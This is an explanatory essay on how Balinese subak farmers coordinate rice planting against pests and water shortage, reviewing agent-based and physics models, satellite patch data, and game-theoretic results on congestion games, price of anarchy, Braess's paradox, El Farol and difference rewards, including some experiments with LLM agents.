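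The same reasoning applies to the high-yielding rice of the 1970s. Doubling every harvest in the table would not change any farmer's best choice, but Lansing and Miller note that the new varieties were also much more vulnerable to pests, which raises ρ. In the game, this gives farmers who switched to them more reason to plant together than before, at a time when officials were telling them to stop doing so.

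The 1998 survey of 150 farmers matches these incentives only roughly. Downstream farmers worried about water, as the game predicts, but so did about half of the upstream farmers, who have no reason to in the game. The 2017 paper describes farmers at the top of their subak's canals as more worried about pests, but in Lansing and Miller's account that clear contrast appears only between whole subaks.

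Taken literally, the downstream answers imply that δ is larger than ρ for most of these farmers, and that they would refuse a shared date unless someone upstream gave up water. However, they answered in 1998, when many subaks were again leaving their fields fallow together. People tend to name the problem they still have, and the shared fallow may already have reduced the pests. The survey is good evidence that upstream and downstream farmers have different worries, but it doesn't show which threshold the real losses exceed.

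### A simulation of 172 subaks

The 172 subaks on the Oos and Petanu rivers in southern Bali affect one another through water and pests, but most of them never meet. Lansing and Kremer built a computer model of these rivers to find out which planting schedules worked best.

*The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, describes what went into the program. Kremer worked out how rainfall turns into river flow in each of 12 catchments and placed every subak on the network of streams and dams. He added each subak's size and cropping pattern, the time each kind of rice takes to ripen, and the rates at which pests breed and spread. The program calculates monthly rainfall, river flow, irrigation demand, rice growth and the number of pests in each subak.

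If the subaks at a dam ask for more water than the river carries, all of them take the same percentage cut. Janssen and Anderies's *Stylized Models to Analyze Robustness of Irrigation Systems* gives the example of a three-month crop that is short of water by 0%, 10% and 50% in successive months. On average it gets (1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.8 of the water it needs, so it yields 20% less than its maximum. Pests then reduce the harvest further, and they spread from subaks with many pests to adjacent subaks with fewer.

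To check the model, Kremer entered the real rainfall and each subak's real planting schedule, then compared the harvests it calculated with the farmers' actual harvests. Over two harvests in 1989, the correlation was about 0.90. This supports the half of the model that deals with water, rice and pests, but it doesn't test how subaks choose their schedules, because Kremer supplied the schedules himself.

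The researchers then held the weather constant and varied how much the subaks coordinated. They had every subak plant at random, all 172 plant together, half plant a month after the other half, or all plant in the clusters that the temples actually formed. With random planting, pests eventually destroyed up to 100% of the crop, while planting all together kept pests few but left the rivers short of water. The *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail* story counts seven such systems and reports that the temples' was the most efficient.

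In other runs, the subaks chose their own schedules instead of following ones set by the researchers. Each began with a random cropping pattern. At the end of every simulated year, a subak compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and, if any had done better, copied the pattern of the best one. It knew nothing about the rest of the river. Wei and colleagues report that average yields rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tonnes per hectare. The subaks usually stopped changing their patterns within ten years, and the final map of schedules looked much like the real one that the temples had produced.

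Copying works here because a group of subaks with the same planting dates grows only while sharing those dates improves harvests. When a subak adopts its neighbour's dates, pests find less to eat between harvests, and both subaks do better. Others nearby then copy them, and the group grows. Once the group is so large that its members run short of water at the same time, subaks just outside it on other dates have better harvests, and the copying stops or reverses. A neighbour's harvest already reflects the effects of water and pests, so no subak has to measure either.

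Lansing and Miller varied the pest damage in the same model. With mild damage, only a few adjacent subaks synchronized their cropping. At the level seen in Bali, large synchronized blocks formed along the tributaries. Greater damage changed little, since most of the possible gains had already been made. In these runs the subaks also ended with nearly equal yields, higher than any of them had at the start. Equal yields help sustain cooperation, because a farmer may not stick to an agreement if he sees that his neighbour is doing much better out of it.

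### How much depends on the copying rule?

In *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2007), Marco Janssen, who studies how communities manage shared resources, used the original model to test whether the result would change if the simulated subaks made their choices differently. Janssen found that the subaks' ability to organize themselves was sensitive both to how pests behave and to how subaks decide.

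He and Anderies rebuilt the model with two kinds of subak. Imitative subaks copied more successful ones, usually nearby, and occasionally tried something random when their own harvests were below average. Adaptive subaks decided each month whether to plant, rather than copying a schedule. One with empty fields planted if it expected enough water and saw few enough pests in its own fields and its neighbours'. Both kinds adjusted their thresholds over time by looking at neighbours that did well.

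Janssen and Anderies then changed the routes pests travel between subaks, deleting some of the original 161 links or adding new ones. They ran each version 100 times, for 100 simulated years each time. The imitators had the best harvests on the original map, but when pests had more routes, they synchronized their planting over too large an area and ran out of water. The adaptive subaks coped better with the extra routes, and their harvests rose significantly when there were fewer routes than on the original map. Imitation worked well only within a narrow range of connections, and Janssen and Anderies warn that the 1993 result "might be an artifact of the particular ecological system".

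This is a serious limit, though perhaps less so for Bali, because the original map shows two real Balinese rivers and farmers there never needed a rule that would work on other maps. Someone using the copying rule elsewhere can't assume that it will stop at the right group size. It is also uncertain whether real subaks imitate their neighbors. Janssen and Anderies point out that nobody has a systematic account of how subaks decide, and meetings of subak heads must involve much more than checking which neighbor had the best harvest. Janssen (2014) released a public copy of the imitation model, *Lansing-Kremer model of the Balinese irrigation system*, which can be used as a starting point for trying other rules.

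Unequal access to water can also make it harder for subaks to coordinate. Okura, Budiasa and colleagues (2018), in *An Application of Agent-based Model for Water Allocation Among the Irrigation Districts*, simulated subaks in another Balinese watershed, the Saba, where only the upstream block could draw water without interruption. When a group's members had unequal access to water, their water use became erratic and they ended up with more separate schedules than groups whose members had equal access.

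### Ten thousand farms on a grid

Kremer had modeled the rivers in detail. In 2017, Lansing and colleagues used a model with no rivers, dams or difference between upstream and downstream, to test whether the trade-off between pests and water was enough by itself to produce a pattern like Bali's.

Their model is a square grid of 100 by 100 farms. Each farm begins with one of four irrigation schedules, chosen at random. After every crop, a farm's harvest is

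harvest = H0 − a/(0.1 + fp) − b·fw

Here H0 is the harvest without any losses. The second term is the loss to pests, where fp is the fraction of farms within two steps on the grid that follow the same schedule. The loss shrinks as fp grows. The last term is the loss to water shortage, where fw is the fraction of all 10,000 farms on the same schedule. The researchers choose a and b, which set how severe the pests and the shortage are. The constant 0.1 keeps the pest loss finite when none of a farm's neighbours share its schedule.

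Each farmer then looks at the farms directly north, south, east and west and uses a fixed rule to pick a schedule for the next crop. All farms adopt their new schedules at once, a small fraction switch at random to represent people who don't conform, and the next crop begins.

The researchers tried four rules, with a = 0.5 and b = 9.6.

| Rule | What a farmer copies | Average harvest |
|---|---|---|
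| Maximum | The neighbour with the best harvest | Rises quickly |
| Majority | The schedule most neighbours use | Rises about as quickly |
| Random | Any neighbour | Ends lower |
| Minority | The schedule fewest neighbours use | Does not improve |

The success of the majority rule slightly weakens the argument that the farmers are solving a problem by trial and error, since under this rule they never look at a harvest. The rule probably succeeds because the farms start with random schedules. With 10,000 farms, each schedule gets close to a quarter of them, which spreads out the demand for water. Following the local majority then forms the clumps that protect against pests. If most farms started on one schedule, the majority rule should make the water shortage worse, whereas farmers who copy the best harvest would move towards the less crowded dates. The published comparison doesn't include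 such a start, so it understates the value of paying attention to results.

The pattern the farms settle into depends on the ratio of b to a. If water is plentiful, they all end up on one schedule. If b is more than about 20 times a, water dominates and the grid breaks up into many small patches. Below that ratio, the farms sort themselves into four large quadrants, one for each schedule, but only after thousands of crops. At the boundary, patches of every size appear, from a few farms to large stretches of the grid. These patches form within about ten crops, or five years at two crops a year, and change little afterwards.

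The water and pest terms use different scales, so a ratio of 20 doesn't mean that water matters 20 times as much as pests. When b is 20 times a, a farm on a schedule used by a quarter of the grid loses 5a to water. The same farm loses about 0.9a to pests if all its neighbours follow its schedule and 10a if none do. The critical ratio also depends on the constant 0.1, which the researchers chose for convenience. The ratio would be about 24 if the constant were 0.05 and about 14 if it were 0.2.

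### Could a planner have done as well?

Lansing and colleagues describe the total harvest at this boundary as maximized. *Optimal harvests without top-down planning* (2017), an announcement from the Austrian research institute IIASA, goes further and describes a maximum payoff for everybody while each individual decides freely. Neither source compares the farmers with a planner, but the formula makes the comparison easy. The following figures are not in the paper but come from putting its settings (H0 = 5, a = 0.5 and b = 9.6) into the formula for three simple layouts.

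| Layout | Pest loss | Water loss | Harvest per farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random planting (fp = 0.25, fw = 0.25) | 0.5/0.35 = 1.43 | 9.6 × 0.25 = 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Four large equal blocks (fp = 1, fw = 0.25) | 0.5/1.1 = 0.45 | 9.6 × 0.25 = 2.40 | 2.15 |
| Everyone together (fp = 1, fw = 1) | 0.5/1.1 = 0.45 | 9.6 × 1 = 9.60 | −5.05 |

The figures are slightly idealized. In a random layout, some farms have almost no neighbours on the same schedule and lose a lot, so the true average is somewhat below 1.17. In the four blocks, farms along the borders lose a little more to pests than those inside. A harvest of −5.05 can only mean complete crop failure.

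No layout can yield more than 2.15 per farm. Average water loss is smallest when each schedule has a quarter of the farms, and pest loss is smallest when all of a farm's neighbours share its schedule, so the interior of the four blocks has the lowest possible value of both. A planner who knew the formula could divide the map into four blocks and do at least as well as the copying farmers. The farmers' irregular patches have far more border than the four blocks, and therefore somewhat more pests, so their harvest is below the maximum by the paper's own formula.

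The farmers get close to the planner's result without knowing the formula. Each sees five harvests, his own and four others, and nobody knows a, b or how many farms share a schedule. With these settings b is 19.2 times a, just below the boundary, so the copying farmers should eventually reach the planner's four blocks too. But even 2,000 crops would take a thousand years at two a year, and the rivers would have changed by then, so the patchwork they reach in five years is more useful to them.

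A planner who knew only half the formula would do much worse. Knowing about pests but not water, the planner would put everyone on the same schedule and lose the crop. A planner who knew only about water would have no reason to choose the four blocks over random planting, because both cause a water loss of 2.40, even though the blocks yield nearly twice as much. The officials of the 1970s were in a similar position, since they had no figure for the fallow's effect on pests.

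### Patches seen from space

Balinese terraces change colour as the rice grows, so satellite images can show which fields are at the same stage. Lansing and colleagues randomly selected cloud-free images of six rice-growing regions and sorted the fields into four stages: growing, harvested, flooded and drained. They then measured the size of each connected patch of fields at the same stage and compared the patches with those in the model.

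In both, small patches are common and large ones are rare. In the region of Gianyar, the share of patches larger than a size s falls in proportion to s to the power −0.93, so the share drops by roughly half each time s doubles. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.93. The exponents for the other regions are also near 1. The model matches these figures when b/a is about 20, the point where patches of all sizes appear.

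The researchers also measured how well a field's stage predicts the stage of another field at different distances. This link weakens only slowly with distance, again roughly as a power law. They conclude that the terraces form a single connected system, in which the state of each patch affects all the others. That conclusion seems strong for Gianyar, where the typical distance over which fields are correlated was 373 metres. A Balinese farm covers about a third of a hectare, so this is the width of six or seven farms, in images that are usually about 60 farms across. The researchers don't claim that the whole island is connected. Groundwater refills Balinese rivers within a kilometre or two of a weir that has emptied them, so the model applies to groups of subaks on a few neighbouring weirs.

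This match rules out fields being planted independently at random and whole regions planting together, because neither would produce patches with this range of sizes. It also shows that a simple trade-off is sufficient to produce the pattern. But nobody measured a and b in Balinese fields. The researchers varied them until the model's patches resembled the real ones, so the critical ratio of 20 is a fit to the images rather than a prediction that the images could have refuted. The images also contain no harvest data, so they can't show that farmers in a region with the right exponent bring in more rice than farmers elsewhere.

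Power laws also have many possible causes. Lansing and colleagues acknowledge this, mentioning that plants in dry country grow in patches of similarly varied sizes. They reply that rice patches also differ in the age of the crop, and that an explanation must account for this. Still, other processes could produce the patch sizes. Subaks differ greatly in area, so if each planted on its own agreed date, the patch sizes would partly reflect the subak sizes, which depend on terrain and on where people dug canals. Chance can also produce a similar exponent. If squares on a large grid are filled at random, at just the density where they first connect from one side to the other, the patch sizes have an exponent of about 1.05 on the scale used for Gianyar.

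### The terraces as a physics problem

Gandica, Lansing and colleagues (2021), in *Bali's ancient rice terraces*, reached a similar pattern without any copying at all. They treated the fields like atoms in a magnet and wrote down a Hamiltonian, which is a physicist's formula for the energy of a whole system:

energy = −a × (adjacent pairs of fields on the same schedule) + b/(N − 1) × (all pairs of fields on the same schedule)

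N is the number of fields. Each pair of neighbouring fields on the same schedule lowers the energy, because it deprives pests of food. Each pair on the same schedule anywhere on the grid raises the energy, because both fields want water at once. (The letters a and b again stand for pests and water, but their values aren't comparable with those in the 2017 model.) Fields tend to switch to schedules that lower the energy, but occasionally they switch to ones that raise it. The temperature sets how often this happens, and Gandica and colleagues associate it with "non-rational" decisions by the subaks. Potential games, in game theory, are based on the same idea of a single quantity that individual moves tend to lower.

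With a = 1, b = 0.05 and few random switches, all the fields end up on one schedule. With b = 1, they form four equal blocks, the layout that gives the best harvest in the 2017 formula. The best layout also depends on the size of the grid. Splitting a landscape into blocks creates borders where pests can cross. The length of these borders grows with the grid's width, but the relief from water shortage grows with its area, so on a large enough grid, even a slight water shortage makes blocks better than a single schedule.

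As the temperature rises, the borders between the four blocks curve, and then the blocks break up. Around that point, at a temperature of about 0.89, patches of many sizes appear. Gandica and colleagues calculate an exponent of 2.036 for them. Their exponents are about one higher than those in the 2017 paper because they count patches of a given size rather than all patches above that size. On this scale, the satellite data give 1.87 for all regions pooled and 1.76 to 2.19 for single regions.

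They point out that 2.036 falls within the range of the satellite estimates, but their method could not have produced 1.87. It calculates the exponent as 2/D + 1, where D describes how fully the largest patch fills the plane. A patch on a flat map can't have a D above 2, so the exponent can't fall below 2. Their conclusion that the subaks organize themselves towards the critical temperature also has a gap. The researchers set the temperature in the simulations, and nothing in the formula would make farmers err exactly as often as the pattern requires.

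Together, the two models weaken the case for inferring how farmers decide from the pattern. In one, farmers copy their neighbours and the pattern depends on the balance of pests and water. In the other, fields respond to the whole landscape and the pattern depends on the rate of mistakes. Both produce patterns close to those in the same images. Both also assume a local benefit from matching nearby fields and a shared loss when too many fields match, and the images are at least consistent with that.

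The videotaped meetings, in which subak heads adjusted their plans to pests and rain, are more direct evidence that farmers respond to this trade-off. A 1985 report by the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, is also more direct evidence. The report, which Lansing and colleagues quote, attributed the explosion of pests to continuous planting where water was sufficient and to planting without a coordinated schedule where it was not.

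Stefan Thurner, a physicist who worked on both models, told the Complexity Science Hub that images like these could help detect weak points in how people manage a landscape. That would work only if changes in the patches reflected changes in the stress on the farmers. Under the trade-off, patches should be larger after pest outbreaks and smaller in dry years. Comparing images of the same valleys across such years would test this better than finding another exponent close to 2.

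## Under what conditions does local adaptation lead to good collective outcomes?

The simulated subaks usually stopped changing their schedules within ten years, and by then they had good harvests. Agents that adapt to one another may instead keep reacting to each other forever, or settle on an arrangement that is worse for everybody than some other one. These are separate problems, and solving one does little to solve the other.

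### Why improvements made one at a time must stop

Suppose four delivery vans drive from the same depot into town, and each has an agent that chooses between two roads. The bypass always takes 45 minutes. The lane takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of vans on it, so a single van needs 10 minutes and four vans need 40 minutes each. Each agent tries only to shorten its own van's trip. All four vans start on the bypass and switch to the lane one at a time.

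| Vans in the lane | Minutes in the lane | Minutes saved by the latest van to switch | Total minutes, all four vans | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 180 | 180 |
| 1 | 10 | 35 | 145 | 145 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 130 | 120 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 135 | 105 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 160 | 100 |

The last column shows a quantity that no agent needs to know about. To calculate it, imagine the vans joining each road one after another, and add up the travel time each has at the moment it joins. With three vans in the lane and one on the bypass, this gives 10 + 20 + 30 + 45 = 105. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) gives the general formula, in which a road with n users contributes

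ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(n)

where ℓ(j) is the travel time with j users, and the potential is the sum over all roads.

When the third van switches, the potential falls by 15, the number of minutes that van saves. The two amounts match for every switch, because a switch removes the last term from one road's sum and adds a new last term to the other's, and those terms are the van's old and new travel times. Every improvement therefore lowers the potential, so the vans can never return to an earlier arrangement. Since there are only finitely many arrangements, the vans must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, where no van can save time by moving alone. In this example, each improvement saves at least 5 minutes and the potential stays between 100 and 180, so the vans can make at most 16 switches, whatever order they move in.

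The economist Robert Rosenthal proved this in 1973 for what are now called congestion games, in which agents choose among resources and the cost of a resource depends only on how many agents use it. A choice may combine several resources, as a route combines several roads. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potential games, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its choice. They also showed that any potential game can be written as a congestion game, as *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems* (2014) notes.

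### What can keep agents from settling

The proof assumes that the vans switch one at a time. Suppose ten vans are all on one of two identical roads. Each agent sees that the other road is empty, and if all ten react at once, they crowd that road and come back the next day. *LoopBench* (2025) tests a similar situation, in which agents in a ring each try to differ in colour from their neighbours, using only two colours. If they all start red and react at once, they all turn blue, then red again. Random hesitation breaks this cycle, as in one of the rules that *LoopBench* uses for comparison, where agents update their colour with probability 0.3. If each of the ten vans switched with probability 0.5, about five would stay where they were.

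LLM agents can swing in the same way. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equivalent routes for 40 rounds. An even split is the equilibrium, and no outcome is better. Each agent then loses 300 points. When each agent received the full transcript of its earlier rounds, the emptier route carried on average about 15% of the agents, or about 3 of the 18. At a split of 3 and 15, agents lose 340 points on average. When the agents received a short summary of the same history instead, the emptier route carried about 40%. People who played the game in an earlier experiment converged on the equilibrium.

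Delayed feedback can undo the benefit of taking turns. If ten agents choose a road one after another but the traffic report comes out only once a day, all ten react to the same outdated report, and the result is the same as if they had chosen at the same time. Agents with old information should react less to it, though this also slows their response to a real change.

Some games have no potential. In the game of the two rice farmers, for example, when pests are mild, the upstream farmer wants their planting dates to match and the downstream farmer doesn't. If both plant on date A, the downstream farmer moves to B. The upstream farmer follows, the downstream farmer moves back to A, and the upstream farmer follows again. Both are then back on date A, although each move helped the farmer who made it. A potential would have fallen with every move, so it could not have returned to its starting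 value.

Differences in taste can also create cycles. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) studies agents who all dislike crowds but to different degrees. They may cycle even when they move one at a time and always choose their best option. However, some sequence of such moves always leads to an equilibrium. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* explains that in games like this, a rule forbidding certain moves at certain times can guarantee that agents reach an equilibrium. Such a rule wouldn't help the two farmers, because no pair of fixed dates is an equilibrium in their game.

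Even when agents' improvements must eventually stop, reaching that point may take far too long. According to *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023), finding an equilibrium without randomness in a general congestion game is PLS-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem in a large class where the task is to find a point that no small step can improve, and computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for all of these problems. The same limit applies to adaptive agents, because a computer could simulate their moves, and if they always settled quickly, the simulation would be a fast method. But this result is about worst cases. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) presents an algorithm that, under mild restrictions, quickly finds an arrangement where no agent could reduce its cost by more than a constant factor.

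### How bad can a settled outcome be?

The four vans do settle, but with all of them in the lane their total travel time is 160 minutes, 23% above the minimum of 130 minutes, which they reach when only two use it. The third van switches to the lane because it saves 15 minutes, although it delays the two vans already there by 10 minutes each. The fourth saves 5 minutes and delays the other three by 30 minutes in total. The potential falls with every switch, including these last two, which increase total travel time.

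The price of anarchy measures the loss caused by selfish choices. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means that selfish choices do no harm. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, but its standard example, which involves two roads, comes from the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920.

In Pigou's example, a very large number of drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so everybody uses it and every trip takes an hour. If only a share x used it, the average trip would take

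x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

hours. This is smallest when its slope, 2x − 1, is zero, so the best value of x is 1/2. Half of the drivers then need half an hour and the others a full hour, for an average of 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that this small example is the worst case when travel times increase linearly with traffic. In any such network, selfish drivers spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best routing. With fewer, larger agents, each of whom noticeably affects traffic, the total is at most 5/2 times the best possible, as Sakos (2025) explains in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*.

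The ratio has no such limit when delay can rise suddenly. If Pigou's narrow road took x to the power 10 hours, it would stay fast until it was nearly full. All the drivers would still use it and take an hour, but moving about a fifth of them to the wide road would reduce the average to 0.28 hours, so the ratio would be 3.5. Higher powers raise it without limit. Computer servers often behave this way, responding quickly until they are almost full and then slowing down sharply. For such cases, Roughgarden and Tardos proved instead that selfish traffic never takes more total time than the best routing of twice as much traffic.

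The worst cases also tend to be fragile. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) cites earlier work on resource-allocation games, which found that in the games with the worst ratios, agents are indifferent between what they do at equilibrium and what they would do in the best outcome. In Pigou's example, when all the drivers take the narrow road, both roads take an hour, so half of the drivers could switch to the wide road without losing any time, and a small incentive might be enough to make them switch.

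### An extra road that slows everyone down

More options can make a group of selfish agents worse off. The mathematician Dietrich Braess found an example in 1968, which Roughgarden and Tardos describe with simple numbers. Drivers can go from one town to another by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a wide road that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is again the share of drivers on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. Half the drivers take each route, and everyone arrives after an hour and a half.

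Then a shortcut opens that takes no time at all and joins the two narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so a driver never loses time by using both narrow roads instead of a narrow road and a wide one. When everybody does this, each narrow road takes a full hour and every trip takes two. A driver who returned to an old route would also need two hours, so no one has a reason to go back. If the drivers agreed to ignore the shortcut, each would save half an hour.

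*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) mentions observations from New York, Boston and Seoul of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make every driver's trip slower. The paradox can also occur without drivers. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device made of strings and springs in which cutting a taut string makes the hanging weight rise.

Goodyear and colleagues also gave their GPT-4o agents a network of this kind, in which the equilibrium cost is 300 points without the extra road and 360 with it. When agents saw a full transcript, including everybody's choices and their own payoffs, an average of only 4.7 out of 18 used the extra road. When they saw a summary of their own choices and of how much better they could have done, an average of 17.7 used it, compared with 14.8 in the earlier experiment with people. The summaries that helped agents split evenly over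 two roads also moved them towards the costlier equilibrium here, so better learning helps the group only when the equilibrium is a good one.

### Why it is harder to differ than to match

Identical agents that follow the same fixed rule and see the same information always make the same choice, so they always succeed at meeting and always fail at spreading out. This is true even when there are far more ways to spread out than to meet. For example, ten vans choosing among ten slots can all meet at one slot in ten ways, and can each take a separate slot in 3,628,800 ways. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) uses the smallest example, in which two identical robots start halfway between two charging bays and either both go left or both go right.

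*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) states this as a provable limit and discusses a solution in which agents exchange random numbers. If ten vans each drew a number below 10,000, they could take their slots in order of those numbers, with less than a 0.5% chance of a tie. The agents have to draw their numbers privately. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) explains that a shared random number leaves the agents as alike as before, and that private numbers may still match, so agents need a way to detect matches.

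*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on games that reward matching choices and games that reward different choices. Two copies of a model each made one choice without communicating, knowing only that the other player was the same model. A score of −1 meant the worst joint outcome, 0 a poor equilibrium, and 1 the best outcome. Games that reward different choices were the hardest. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 on them but above zero on the matching games. The two most capable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well on both.

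Two agents with the same rule and the same information can hardly come close to a perfect score when they have to differ, so the copies that succeeded probably used some difference between them. The most likely one is that the researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which is enough if both copies think of giving the first option to Player 1. If so, a strong model can exploit even a trivial label. Matching isn't always easy for copies either. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes tests in which agents that tried to predict one another split up when several meeting points were equally obvious.

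The best-known version of the problem of spreading out comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur and is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In Arthur (1994), *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, 100 people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't talk beforehand and know only past attendance. Any forecast that everyone believes turns out wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night, and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

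Arthur simulated people who each had a random handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever of their rules had recently been the most accurate. Average attendance always converged to 60. If most of the rules in use had kept predicting crowds, few people would have come, which would have made the rules that predicted quiet nights more accurate and brought people back. People kept switching rules, but on average 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 visitors and 60% predicted fewer.

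Nobody designed this balance, but it depended on the variety of rules Arthur assigned. He notes that if every rule always predicted fewer than 60 visitors, all 100 people would come every week. If everyone had the same rules and the same history, they would all go or all stay at home. An average of 60 is also weak evidence of success, since a bar with 80 visitors one week and 40 the next has the same average and is unpleasant every other week. LLM agents have produced a roughly similar pattern. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes an earlier study in which attendance among 20 LLM agents fluctuated slightly above capacity.

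According to Arthur's page *The El Farol Bar Problem*, the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the bar problem into the minority game in 1997. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. With 101 agents, any split of 50 and 51 is an equilibrium, since a loser who changed sides would make the other side larger. *Statics and dynamics* classifies the minority game as a congestion game, so agents who moved one at a time would settle into an equilibrium. Coordination is difficult because the agents must choose at the same time, with no indication of which agents should go where.

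### Charging agents for the harm they cause

In Pigou's example, drivers overuse the narrow road because they ignore the delay they cause one another, and a toll can make them take that delay into account. When a share x of the drivers is on the narrow road, one more driver delays the others by a total of x hours. The best split is x = 1/2, so the toll should equal the value of half an hour to a driver. Counting the toll as half an hour, a trip then takes x + 1/2 hours on the narrow road and 1 hour on the wide road. Drivers switch roads until the two are equal, at x = 1/2, and the average driving time is 3/4 of an hour.

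The toll doesn't immediately benefit the drivers. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, so everyone loses the equivalent of an hour, as they did before the toll. The whole gain, worth a quarter of an hour per driver, goes to the toll collector, and drivers are better off only if it is returned to them in some form.

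Setting a fixed toll on the narrow road requires knowing how fast delay rises with traffic, how long the wide road takes, and what an hour is worth to drivers. A toll that changes with traffic requires less information. When a share x of drivers takes the narrow road, the trip takes x hours. If the toll always equals the value of x hours, the trip and toll together amount to 2x hours, and drivers stop joining when 2x equals the time on the wide road. Suppose the wide road improves and takes only 0.6 hours. The best share on the narrow road is then 0.3, and the changing toll leads drivers to it without a new calculation, whereas the old fixed toll would leave only a tenth of all drivers there. Even the changing toll requires someone who can measure the traffic and knows how much each extra driver slows the rest.

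The same charge corrects the four vans' route choices. If each van in the lane pays for the minutes it adds to the others' trips, the third van faces 30 minutes of driving and a charge equal to 20 minutes, so it stays on the 45-minute bypass. The charge makes the potential equal to the total travel time. The vans still have to stop switching routes eventually, but now every switch that lowers a van's own driving time plus charge also lowers the group's total travel time.

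A designer who builds the agents can put this charge into their goals. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) set each agent's reward to the group's result minus what it would have been without that agent. They called this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never been born. Later researchers call it a difference reward, including Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

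Wolpert and colleagues tested it on a harder version of Arthur's bar problem. Each week, 168 learning agents chose one of seven nights. A night with y visitors was worth y · exp(−y/6) to the group, a value that peaks at six visitors and is close to zero for a large crowd. They compared three ways of rewarding the agents and measured the group's weekly result after 2,000 weeks.

| Each agent's reward | Typical attendance | Group result |
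|---|---|---|
| An equal share of its own night's value | About 24 every night | 3.25 |
| The whole group's result | In between | 6.01 |
| The difference it makes to the group's result | 6 on six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |

Although the equal shares add up to the group's total, an agent that joins a pleasant night considers only its own share and ignores how much worse it makes the night for others. Agents therefore kept moving to the better nights until all seven were about equally overcrowded.

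Rewarding every agent with the group's result removes this conflict but makes learning hard. The reward also depends on 167 other agents' choices, so an agent can barely detect the effect of its own. These agents did reach the best arrangement, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), compare this to stock options, which motivate people better in a small company than in a large one, where no employee can see their own effect on the share price. A good reward therefore has to be aligned with the group's result and sensitive mainly to the agent's own choice. A difference reward meets both conditions, and an agent here can calculate it from just the attendance on its own night.

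The best arrangement sends 132 of the 168 agents to a night that nobody enjoys. They stay because each agent is rewarded for its effect on the group. If one of them switched to a good night, it would slightly spoil that night as the seventh visitor without improving the one it left. A single owner of all the agents may accept this. The owners of ten competing vans would not, and they could give their agents a different goal. Tolls are better suited to agents with different owners because they work even when agents keep their own goals, but someone must have the authority to collect them.

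### Five conditions, and how the rice farmers met them

Nobody has proved that any short list of conditions guarantees a good outcome, but these results suggest that local adaptation works best when:

- what benefits an agent also benefits the group;
- agents see the results of their choices soon and clearly;
- harm comes back to the agent that causes it;
- agents differ from one another, or have a way to become different;
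- agents can afford mistakes and correct them.

The farmers' interests were only partly aligned. A shared planting date could be best for two neighbours together but not for the downstream farmer, unless the upstream farmer let more water through as compensation.

Farmers got clear feedback on how well a schedule had worked, but only at harvest. They could look at their neighbours' fields all year. Seeing what others do can also harm a group, as Ilami and Heydari (2026) found in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. They had ten copies of a small language model play six games and varied how many of the others' past moves each agent could see. Seeing more tended to help, or at least did no harm, in the three games where private and group interests largely agreed. It tended to lower the group's result in the two games that reward free-riding and in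 a version of the bar problem. In a game about paying into a common pool, the group did best when agents saw nothing of each other, because agents who could see others' contributions mostly copied the low ones.

Ilami and Heydari also found that in the games with conflicting interests, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a single link, which lowered the result by 13 to 33% compared with the best layout. They suggest that each cluster settled into its own bad habit. Stronger models may copy less than the small one they used. Still, the finding suggests that good schedules will spread among farmers who see their neighbours' good harvests, but that theft may spread too if they see neighbours stealing water. It also gives some reason to think that temple meetings between subaks helped by showing each group the others' habits.

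Farmers who planted out of step suffered from the resulting pests themselves, but those who took too much water did not bear the harm they caused. This is the weakest point in the farmers' position, and it helps explain why the subaks fined people for stealing water.

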